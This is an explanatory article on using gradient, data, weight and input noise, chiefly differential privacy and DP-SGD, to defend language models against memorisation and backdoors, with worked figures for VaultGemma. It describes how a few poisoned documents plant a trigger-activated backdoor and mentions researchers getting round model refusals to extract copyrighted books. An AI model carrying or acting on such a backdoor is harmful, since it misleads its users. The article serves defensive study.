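# Noise injection as a defence against backdoors and memorisation in neural networks

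## What memorisation and backdoors are, and why noise acts on both

Noise injection is the deliberate addition of random values to a neural network's gradients, training data, weights or inputs, during training or use. As a defence, it aims to prevent any small set of training examples, or any small pattern in an input, from determining what the network does. Researchers apply it in particular to two faults, memorisation and backdoors. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training examples exactly or almost exactly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. The same noise can act on both because both arise when a few training examples gain a large, specific influence on the model.

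A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers by trial and correction. The training program takes a small batch of examples, runs the network on each, and measures how far each output lies from the wanted one. For a language model, the wanted output is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a real text. The program then works out a gradient for each example: a list that holds, for every weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight went up. Moving the weights a little way against the average gradient reduces the error on the batch. One step looks like this:

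new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here w stands for the weights, B for the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B for their gradients, and η for a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. An example can change the model only through its own term in these sums. But the formula doesn't limit the size of that term, and many copies of one example, or many examples that share a feature, can push the weights in the same direction step after step.

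### Memorisation

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* four commercial systems reproduced in tests in August and September 2025. In reply to plain requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, but once the researchers had got round the refusals, Claude reproduced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. These figures come from single runs with the most productive settings; across the eleven in-copyright books tested, most experiments yielded 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the percentages do not carry over to them. The Claude result shows that training the model to refuse had hidden the text without removing it. Outputs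 of this kind now figure in copyright lawsuits.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Memorisation is a property of the model's weights, while extraction is the appearance of memorised text in an output. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, which is valid only when the match is long enough to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, about 37 words. The standard test, discoverable extraction, gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it produces the real continuation. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long.

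The length of the continuation strongly affects how much apparent memorisation could be mere predictability. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries that postdate it. With 10-token continuations, the model got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. The rate expected from predictability alone, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so predictability could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

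Cooper rejects the headline numbers of a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, on similar grounds. The paper reported that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set). But it counted matches of only five words, pooled them over 100 outputs per excerpt, and used prompts that contained detailed summaries of the same passages. Such figures are weak evidence for judging a defence against memorisation.

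### Backdoors

A backdoor commonly enters a model through poisoned examples, which are training examples that an attacker has inserted or altered. The trigger is the pattern or condition that activates the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a small language model that learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model says Lima. In the poisoned version, a short meaningless phrase before the same question makes the model agree that the capital is Quito.

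The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and it is close to 1.00 when the backdoor works. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, stays where it was, at about 0.88 for Khilar's models. Testing the model on ordinary questions therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor, and a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens allows far too many possible trigger phrases to try one by one.

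Very few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the attack less effective.

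### The common cause

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give influence an exact meaning. For an image classifier, they measure how strongly training memorises an example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(the model labels i correctly, after training with i) − P(the model labels i correctly, after training without i)

The probabilities are taken over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. To measure the influence of i on a test image, we compare how likely the model is to label that test image correctly when i is included in training and when it is left out. To estimate these quantities for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. They found 1,462 test images whose correct labelling depended heavily on at least one memorised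 training image, and 1,298 of these depended on only one.

This is memorisation of labels, which is weaker than reciting a text, but it shows that one example in a very large set can decide an output. It also gives an early idea of how much accuracy a defence will lose. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4%, against 2.6% for the same number of images picked at random. Many of the memorised images were odd or mislabelled, but others were the only ones from which the model could learn a rare kind of object.

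The experiments reviewed in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggest that a model usually has to see a text many times before it can reproduce it verbatim, and most sequences in a very large training set leave no detectable trace. A famous novel is quoted and copied all over the web, so it presumably meets that condition easily.

Repetition also links memorised passages to backdoors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* that a backdoor is a finer-grained form of memorisation, in which the model memorises the trigger, an element that many examples share, together with the output the attacker attached to it. Working mainly with text classifiers, they prove that an upper bound on the model's error in this association falls as the trigger becomes more frequent in the training data. Manoj and Blum also show, in *Excess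 Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), that for two-class problems a quantity they call memorisation capacity determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that networks also tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. Exceptions include a trigger patch so small that routine alterations of the training images may have blurred it. Faster learning would make sense if the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction while clean examples push in many. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) treat poisoning and extraction as opposite directions of one link, with poisoning running from data to model and extraction from model to data. They cite work in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a given example had been in the training set.

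### What noise can hide

Noise can mask the influence of a single number on an average. Suppose we publish the average of 1,000 numbers, each between −1 and 1, plus a random value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Replacing one number changes it by at most 2, so the average moves by at most 2/1,000 = 0.002, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. An observer who knows the other 999 numbers and has to guess from the published figure alone whether the number was replaced will be right at most 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

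Replacing 100 numbers can move the average by 0.2, which is twenty standard deviations of the noise, and the observer will then almost never be wrong. With 10 replacements, the shift is up to 0.02 and the best guess succeeds 84% of the time. The success rate depends on the ratio of the largest possible shift to the standard deviation of the noise, which Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) write as μ = Δf/σ in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*.

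The 1,000 numbers can represent how much each of 1,000 training examples changes one weight. The noise then hides the effect of a passage that occurs once, but not the combined effect of a hundred poisoned examples that all change the weight in the same direction.

The calculation depends on the numbers being limited to between −1 and 1. Without that limit, a single value of a million would move the average by 1,000, and enough noise to hide the change would make the average useless. Gradients have no natural limit, so DP-SGD, the standard method of training with noisy gradients, imposes one. The calculation also depends on the size of the data set. With 50 numbers instead of 1,000, replacing one can move the average by up to 0.04, and hiding that change takes twenty times as much noise.

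### Differential privacy and calibrated noise

Differential privacy turns this kind of hiding into a guarantee: adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training only within a stated bound. In symbols, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all data sets x and x′ that differ in one example and for every set S of possible outcomes,

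P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The numbers ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. One example can raise the probability of an outcome by about 11% with ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 with ε = 1, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 with ε = 8. δ is a small allowance for cases in which those limits do not hold.

The guarantee applies to the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model. The US standards agency NIST has published advice on checking such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025). Values of ε are not directly comparable when researchers define a single change differently. Some count replacing an example as one change, as the averaging calculation does, while others count it as two, a removal and an addition.

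How much noise does the guarantee take? In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, tied the amount to the sensitivity of a calculation, the most that any single entry can change its result. "Calibrated" noise is noise scaled in this way to the largest influence one example can have. It depends on the sensitivity and on the chosen budget, and not on what the data happen to contain. Dwork and colleagues drew their noise from the Laplace distribution. For Gaussian noise, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give

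σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ the sensitivity. With Δ = 0.002, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ comes to 0.0097. The noise of 0.01 in the averaging calculation is thus just enough for that budget.

The bound weakens quickly when more examples change. Under the group rule in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), k changed examples turn ε into kε, and δ grows as well. At ε = 1, the bound allows a factor of 20 for three changed examples and a factor with 44 digits for a hundred, so the inequality still holds but is too loose to be useful. Noise calibrated to one example at ε = 1 therefore gives no useful guarantee against the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, or for a passage that occurs 250 times. To keep the total ε at 1 in these cases, a defender would have to train at ε = 0.004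 per example, with roughly 250 times the noise.

The differential privacy guarantee does limit an attacker who poisons only a few examples. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change only k training items cannot push a differentially private learner arbitrarily far towards the attacker's goal. Even when the bound is too weak to rule out an attack, the attack may still fail, so experiments are needed to test it. Noise can also help the attacker. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out that when a server collects data or updates from many participants, noise that masks each honest contribution can also mask a malicious one.

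### Where the noise can enter

Which kind of noise a defender can use depends on how much of the model's production the defender controls.

| Where the noise goes | What the defender must control | What the noise disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The training run, down to each example's gradient | The pull of single examples on the weights |
| Training data | The data set before training, and the training too if the method needs many noisy copies | Details of examples, including any trigger in them |
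| Weights | The file of the finished model, but no training data | Associations that the model has already learned |
| Inputs and prompts | Only what passes from the user to the model | The trigger as it arrives |

A company that trains its own model can choose any of these. A company that downloads a model can add noise to the weights and the inputs, and a customer who uses a model over the internet can add noise only to the inputs.

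Adding noise to the data reduces accuracy more than adding it to a result computed from the data, at least where each record needs its own protection. Suppose the owners of the 1,000 numbers trust nobody and add noise to each number before handing it over. The noise must now hide a change of 2 in a single number, so it needs a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the 1,000 noisy numbers still leaves an error of about 0.32, some thirty times the 0.01 that was enough before. Gradient noise avoids most of this loss of accuracy because the training program adds it after summing over many examples.

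Adding noise to a trained network's weights could in principle provide a privacy guarantee, but only if the maximum effect of one training example on those weights were known, and for deep networks it rarely is. Adding noise to inputs can support a different guarantee, which covers small changes to the input.

### Randomness that gives no guarantee

Engineers also add noise for regularisation, which means discouraging a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data so that it does better on new data. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* derives the effect of adding Gaussian noise to a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. On average, the noise penalises functions that fluctuate rapidly, and it yields "calibrated" classifiers, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. This sense of the word is unrelated to sensitivity.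 Such regularisation may well reduce memorisation, but it does not limit the influence of any single example, so it gives no ε. Feldman and Zhang note that regularised networks in an earlier study still memorised a significant fraction of randomly labelled examples.

A language model normally picks each next token at random, according to probabilities that it computes, and this sampling does not change the weights. If a memorised passage comes out with probability p on one try, it comes out at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, 300 tries give a 95% chance. Cooper and colleagues applied this reasoning to Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, and the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, and 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 tries. Sampling does not disable a backdoor either.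 When Souly and colleagues sampled their models' outputs in the ordinary way, the trigger still produced gibberish.

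## Choosing the noise level in training

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard method of training with noisy gradients. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave the method the form that developers still use for neural networks. Its central setting is the noise multiplier σ. The protection that a given σ provides depends on how many examples go into each update, how many updates there are, and what counts as one example.

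### One step of DP-SGD

1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the n training examples enters it independently with probability q = B/n, so the batches vary in size around the expected size B.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Measure the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and shrink any gradient longer than the clipping norm C to length C.
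4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add to every entry of the sum an independent random value from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B, and move the weights against the result.

As a formula:

new w = w − (η / B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

The sum runs over the examples in the batch, ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient gᵢ, and N(0, σ²C²) stands for the noise.

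Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C limits that example's influence on a training step. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged, while one of length 20 is scaled down to length 1 without changing direction. Adding or removing an example then changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise must be scaled to this sensitivity. Many training programs also clip gradients for stability but, as Abadi and colleagues remark, they usually do so after averaging the batch, which does not limit the contribution of any single example.

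Clipping alone gives no ε, because an observer who knew all the other gradients in the batch could subtract them from the sum to recover the remaining one. The noise prevents this. Its standard deviation is σ times C, where C is the largest contribution that one example can make. Doubling C doubles both this limit and the noise, so ε depends on σ and not on C, as Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to DP-fy ML*. A defender can therefore tune C for accuracy. A very low C discards differences between gradients, while a very high one adds too much noise relative to the size of most gradients.

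The divisor B is the expected batch size. If the program divided by the actual size, one extra example would change the scale of the whole update as well as the sum, and the noise level does not account for the change in scale. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats the two versions as different mechanisms. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the divisor must be the expected size when batches are drawn randomly.

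### How ε grows over the steps

Each training step produces another noisy result computed from the data. An observer who saw many of these results could average out some of the noise, so ε has to rise with the number of steps. A procedure called a privacy accountant, usually a software library, calculates the total ε.

The crudest way to compute the total privacy loss is to add up the ε of every step, which gives a valid but far too loose upper bound. For Gaussian noise, Chua and colleagues use an exact rule: an example that takes part in E known steps has the same protection as in a single step with noise multiplier σ/√E, so taking part in four steps halves the effective noise.

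Random sampling lowers the total privacy loss because most examples are absent from any given step, and the observer does not know which. If a step is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in the batch, and each example is sampled with probability q, the step is roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the whole data set when ε is small. For larger ε, the first term is closer to q(e^ε − 1), so sampling helps less when the noise in each step is weak.

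Better proofs have greatly lowered the reported ε without any change to the training. For batches that hold 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues report that the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 and their accountant gave 1.26. Later accountants are tighter still. For a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, Ponomareva and colleagues report ε = 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62, about eight times as large, after a hundred passes.

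These totals assume that the observer sees every intermediate update, although a company usually releases only the final model. Ponomareva and colleagues expected better accounting to show that the true guarantees are stronger, but this now looks doubtful for deep networks. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result that hiding the intermediate updates does not, in general, improve the bound for randomly sampled batches. Improving it would require further assumptions, such as one about the shape of the error function.

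The accountant's ε is also valid only if the training program samples its batches at random, as the accountant assumes. Most training systems instead shuffle the data and cut them into batches of fixed size, which is faster, and many papers have reported the ε for random sampling anyway. Chua and colleagues prove that the true ε with shuffling can be considerably higher, and their earlier work found a large gap when σ is small. They propose sampling at random, then padding short batches with blank examples and trimming long ones so that the hardware always receives batches of the same size. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend DP-FTRL when random sampling is impossible, as in training spread over many phones. This related method adds noise that is correlated from step to step, and its guarantee does not rely on random sampling.

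### VaultGemma's settings

VaultGemma is a billion-weight language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the first step and released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives all the settings.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch size B | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Length of a sequence | 1,024 tokens |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
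| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The noise in each entry of the averaged update has a standard deviation of

σC / B = 0.614 C / 517,989 ≈ 0.0000012 C

or about a millionth of the clipping norm. Over the whole run, training processed

517,989 × 100,000 × 1,024 ≈ 53 trillion token positions.

The data set holds 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so training used each sequence about four times on average. Each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given batch.

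Before the division by B, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C, which is less than the largest contribution of a single sequence. Most of VaultGemma's protection must therefore come from the sampling. If every sequence had taken part in four steps that an observer could identify in advance, the exact rule for Gaussian noise would give ε ≈ 25 at the same δ. Random sampling reduces this to 2. VaultGemma's ε therefore does not apply to a training run that uses the same σ but shuffles the data.

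Google sampled at random, using the padding and trimming method of Chua and colleagues. The training system had room for 524,288 sequences per step (2,048 chips × 4 sequences × 64 rounds). That is 6,299 more than the expected batch size, a margin of almost nine standard deviations, so trimming would almost never have been necessary.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe a convention of setting δ well below 1/n, for instance at 1/n^1.1. VaultGemma does not meet this convention, since its δ is slightly above 1/n, which is 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for 12.7 billion sequences. The convention guards against methods that could, with probability δ, publish someone's data outright. DP-SGD does not fail in that way, because a somewhat weaker bound still holds when its stated bound fails.

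### Why large batches make the noise affordable

Step 5 adds the same amount of noise whether the batch holds a thousand sequences or half a million. To the extent that the clipped gradients agree, their sum grows in proportion to the batch size. Dividing by B therefore preserves the strength of their common direction and reduces the noise by a factor of B.

The average of clipped gradients can be at most C long. VaultGemma's noise has a total length of about σC√d/B, where d is the number of weights (about a billion) and B is the batch size, which gives 0.04C. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would be about 19C long, far larger than any component the gradients share. Smaller batches would permit a somewhat smaller σ, because each sequence would be used less often, but nowhere near the 500-fold reduction needed to offset the change in batch size. The noise also points in a new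 random direction at every step, so over many steps it largely cancels while the shared component accumulates.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls σ/B the noise-batch ratio and uses it to predict how well a model will learn. This works because the added noise is usually much larger than the chance variation between batches. In the language-model experiments in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning* (2026), the length of the noise was 26 to 192 times an upper bound on that variation. The same comparison gives about 27 for VaultGemma, even with its very large batches.

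The gain from larger batches is limited because they raise q, which weakens the effect of sampling and requires a larger σ. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning* distinguishes two cases. With few passes through the data and σ below about 1, the required σ hardly changes with B, so the noise in the average gradient falls almost as 1/B. With many passes and σ above 1, σ has to rise as √B, so the noise falls only as 1/√B. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that returns diminish beyond a batch size of roughly n√(ε/T), where T is the number of steps. For VaultGemma, this is about 57 million sequences, a hundred times the batch size Google used, so Google must have been limited by computing power.

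On a fixed computing budget, larger batches require reductions elsewhere, such as in model size or sequence length. McKenna and colleagues found that the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one for the same computation. VaultGemma's training processed about 53,000 tokens per weight, while the usual advice for ordinary training is 20. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches. Many researchers therefore cannot train private models from scratch. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) calls such training infeasible at the scale its comparison needed and uses VaultGemma as a reference point instead.

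### What counts as one example

The developer decides what counts as one example under the guarantee. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Data preparation combines several short documents into one sequence and splits a long document across several. Shortening the sequences to save computation therefore also reduced the amount of text that the guarantee covers as one example.

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, explain what this means in practice. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model trained without that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. They add that it would be better to protect all of a person's data together when the developer knows which data belongs to which person.

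To protect a person, the training program combines everything that person contributed into one update, clips it to length C, and adds noise to the sum of everyone's clipped updates. The same method can protect whole documents. Using larger units reduces their number, n, which raises the sampling rate q at a given batch size, so training needs more noise to reach the same ε.

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing how much data it covers. Google trained a model for its phone keyboard to predict the next word in Spanish, with ε = 8.9 for all the text on one device. VaultGemma has an ε of 2, where lower means stronger protection, but this covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Five sequences by the same writer bring the total to 10, so the keyboard model may well give better protection to someone who writes a lot.

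### Several examples that belong together

The group rule, which turns ε into kε for k changed examples, follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose two data sets differ in k sequences. We can get from one to the other by k single changes. Each change multiplies the bound on a probability by e^ε and adds δ, and every later change also multiplies the δ added before it. After k changes we have

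P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The series in brackets adds up to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), the multiplier that *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* states for δ. For VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ this gives:

| Related sequences k | kε | Factor e^(kε) | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
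| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.000021 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | 3.4 |
| 250 | 500 | 1.4 × 10²¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰⁶ |

A bound with δ above 1 rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. By this formula, the guarantee is therefore empty for 13 or more related sequences. At 250, the number of poisoned documents that was enough to implant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, δ exceeds 1 by two hundred orders of magnitude.

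The stated guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples. This matters because Google weighted its sources by quality, and the preparation program could draw one document into the data up to seven times. For most sources, it drew documents fewer than three times.

The protection left at k = 7 depends on how likely the model is to produce the output without those seven sequences. A model that can only guess a ten-digit number has a one in ten billion chance of getting it right. If the number occurs in one training sequence, the guarantee keeps the chance that the model produces it on a given try below about one in 1.2 billion. If it occurs in seven, the limit is about one in 7,000, which is much weaker but still useful. For any output that the model would produce at least once in a million tries without the seven sequences, the limit is above 1 and so gives no protection.

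Long documents get less protection. A document of 1,500 tokens does not fit into one sequence, so seven copies occupy at least 14 sequences, and under the formula, the document as a whole has no protection.

This conversion uses only the pair (ε, δ) and ignores how DP-SGD works, so it exaggerates the loss. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, shows how to compute the guarantee for a group directly by accounting for how many of its members are likely to fall into the same batch. In a test case with 2,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, a widely used library that relies on the general conversion returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. The direct calculation gave an ε that grew almost in proportion to k.

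A direct calculation for VaultGemma would therefore give better figures for 7, 12 and 13 sequences, perhaps much better. The technical report gives ε only for single sequences. For 250 sequences, the direct method would still not give a useful guarantee, because ε would be near 500 if it grew in proportion to the number of sequences.

### Setting σ for a new model

Because of these dependencies, the developer first chooses the privacy unit and checks how often content recurs in the data, then determines n, δ and the target ε. Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 strong, ε ≤ 10 reasonable, and anything higher weak or formally meaningless without further evidence. Their scale is for whole persons, or for data in which each person contributes one example, so it does not directly apply to VaultGemma's ε of 2.

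The computing budget then determines the model size, the batch size and the number of steps. The developer then runs the accountant repeatedly to find the smallest σ that meets the target. Libraries such as Google's automate this search. Abadi and colleagues also prove a rule of thumb that σ must be at least a constant times q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. It holds only when ε is small compared with q²T, which is about 0.0002 for VaultGemma. The rule helps show how the quantities trade off, but it cannot replace the accountant for a run with few passes through the data.

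Increasing just one of the privacy budget (ε), the computing power and the amount of data soon stops helping. McKenna and colleagues computed the noise-batch ratio for many combinations of the three and found that a larger ε helps little unless the batch or the data set also grows. Beyond a certain point, more computing power helps little without more data or a larger ε. For a model with a billion weights, they suggest data from a billion people and an ε of around 10.

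Developers choose the clipping norm and the learning rate (η in the formula) last, usually after several trial runs. Each trial on the private data reveals a little more about that data, so developers who report ε carefully also state whether it covers the trials. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers to publish this along with the privacy unit, the definition of a single change, the accountant and how the program formed its batches.

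Two models with the same ε can differ greatly in what they memorise. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD under many combinations of batch size, steps and learning rate, adjusting σ each time to keep (ε, δ) the same. They kept only the models that had learned their task well. In one test, they fine-tuned models on invented author profiles and then prompted them for each author's genre. At ε = 8, some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B gave the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others had learned almost none of the genres. The training data contained several paraphrases of each profile, so the guarantee, which applies to single examples, did not fully protect the facts in the profiles. This explains why a model could learn the genres at all, but not why models with the same guarantee differed so much.

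Increasing the batch size, the number of steps or the learning rate was associated with more memorisation at the same ε. The first two are also the usual ways to recover accuracy under noise. A developer with several models that have the same ε and similar accuracy should therefore measure what each has memorised before choosing between them.

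## What noisy training does for language models, and what it costs

### What VaultGemma reproduces

The technical report *VaultGemma* describes how Google tested the model for memorisation using discoverable extraction. Google took about a million samples from the training data, spread evenly over its sources, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. A match on every token counted as exact memorisation, and a match with up to 10% of the tokens altered counted as approximate. VaultGemma showed neither kind. All the Gemma models trained without noise showed some memorisation, though the newer ones showed less. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe, so later improvements to the recipe can't explain its result.

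Zero matches in a million samples imply, with 95% confidence, that the true memorisation rate is below about three in a million. VaultGemma's training data holds some 12.7 billion sequences, so the model could still have memorised up to roughly 38,000 of them. A sample drawn evenly from web text also consists mostly of passages that occur once, and language models rarely memorise those even without noise.

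*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) looked for memorisation where it was most likely, using a benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, a public 800 GB collection of English text. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile. Its first half is always followed there by the same second half, which is neither a simple repetition nor already contained in the first. The benchmark includes only passages whose second half a model can produce from some prompt. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

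| Model | Exact, one try | Up to 10% different, one try | Exact, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

VaultGemma thus completed about 1,100 of the passages word for word, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B.

Both this result and Google's are consistent with the guarantee, which limits how much a single sequence of 1,024 tokens can affect the model. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may well occur far more often in 13 trillion tokens of training data, and each copy in another sequence pushes the weights further in the same direction. Under the general group rule, VaultGemma has no guarantee for 13 or more related sequences. Google mostly tested text that the guarantee covers, while Diwan and colleagues tested text that it covers weakly or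 not at all. Their 7.6% rate is for passages chosen because they are easy to memorise, so it is a poor guide to the training data as a whole.

The second study also has weaknesses. Google has not published the training data, so the researchers could not check that it contains these passages. Models can also complete text they were not trained on, and the study had no control group of such text. Predictability alone probably doesn't explain the 7.6% rate, since Cooper and colleagues found a rate of only 0.04% at the same length in their control group of unseen Wikipedia passages. But text that recurs across the web is often formulaic, and so easier to guess than an encyclopaedia. One published completion is hard to explain by guessing, because VaultGemma supplied the second half of a cryptographic hash, a long string of characters with no visible pattern, when given the first half.

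It is also unclear how much of the 30% reduction came from the noise. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many weights as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is a similar size to VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model, so it would complete fewer predictable passages even if the noise had prevented no memorisation. With continuations of 75 tokens, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3% and Gemma 2 2B's to 7.8%, which widens the gap to 45%. But a weaker model would also fall further behind as the text gets longer, so the wider gap doesn't show how much the noise helped.

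Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the phone number, email or postal address of someone with a common first name. Two of the answers (1%) matched real people's public details. The prompts were built from six templates and ten names, so at most 60 were different, and with the settings used the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The 1% is therefore not a meaningful rate, and the researchers do not treat it as calibrated evidence of memorisation either.

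### What the noise costs in quality

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without noise, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last column shows the expected score from random guessing.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
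| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

On HellaSwag, Gemma 3 1B scores 36 points above guessing and VaultGemma only 14. The proportional drop is largest on TriviaQA, which makes sense because the test measures recall of individual facts, many of which appear in few documents. Noise that hides what single sequences contribute will also hide many of these facts.

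Google concludes from the comparison that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair as an average, but GPT-2 is clearly better on HellaSwag and VaultGemma on TriviaQA. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B is not due to noise alone, since Gemma 3 1B was also trained with newer methods and on different data.

Gemma 2 2B is twice the size of VaultGemma but was trained on the same mixture of data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compares the two by having them write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program splits each generated article into individual claims and checks them against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 50.3% of Gemma 2 2B's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's. VaultGemma's training data probably included the real articles,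 but the model scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), whose training ended before they were written.

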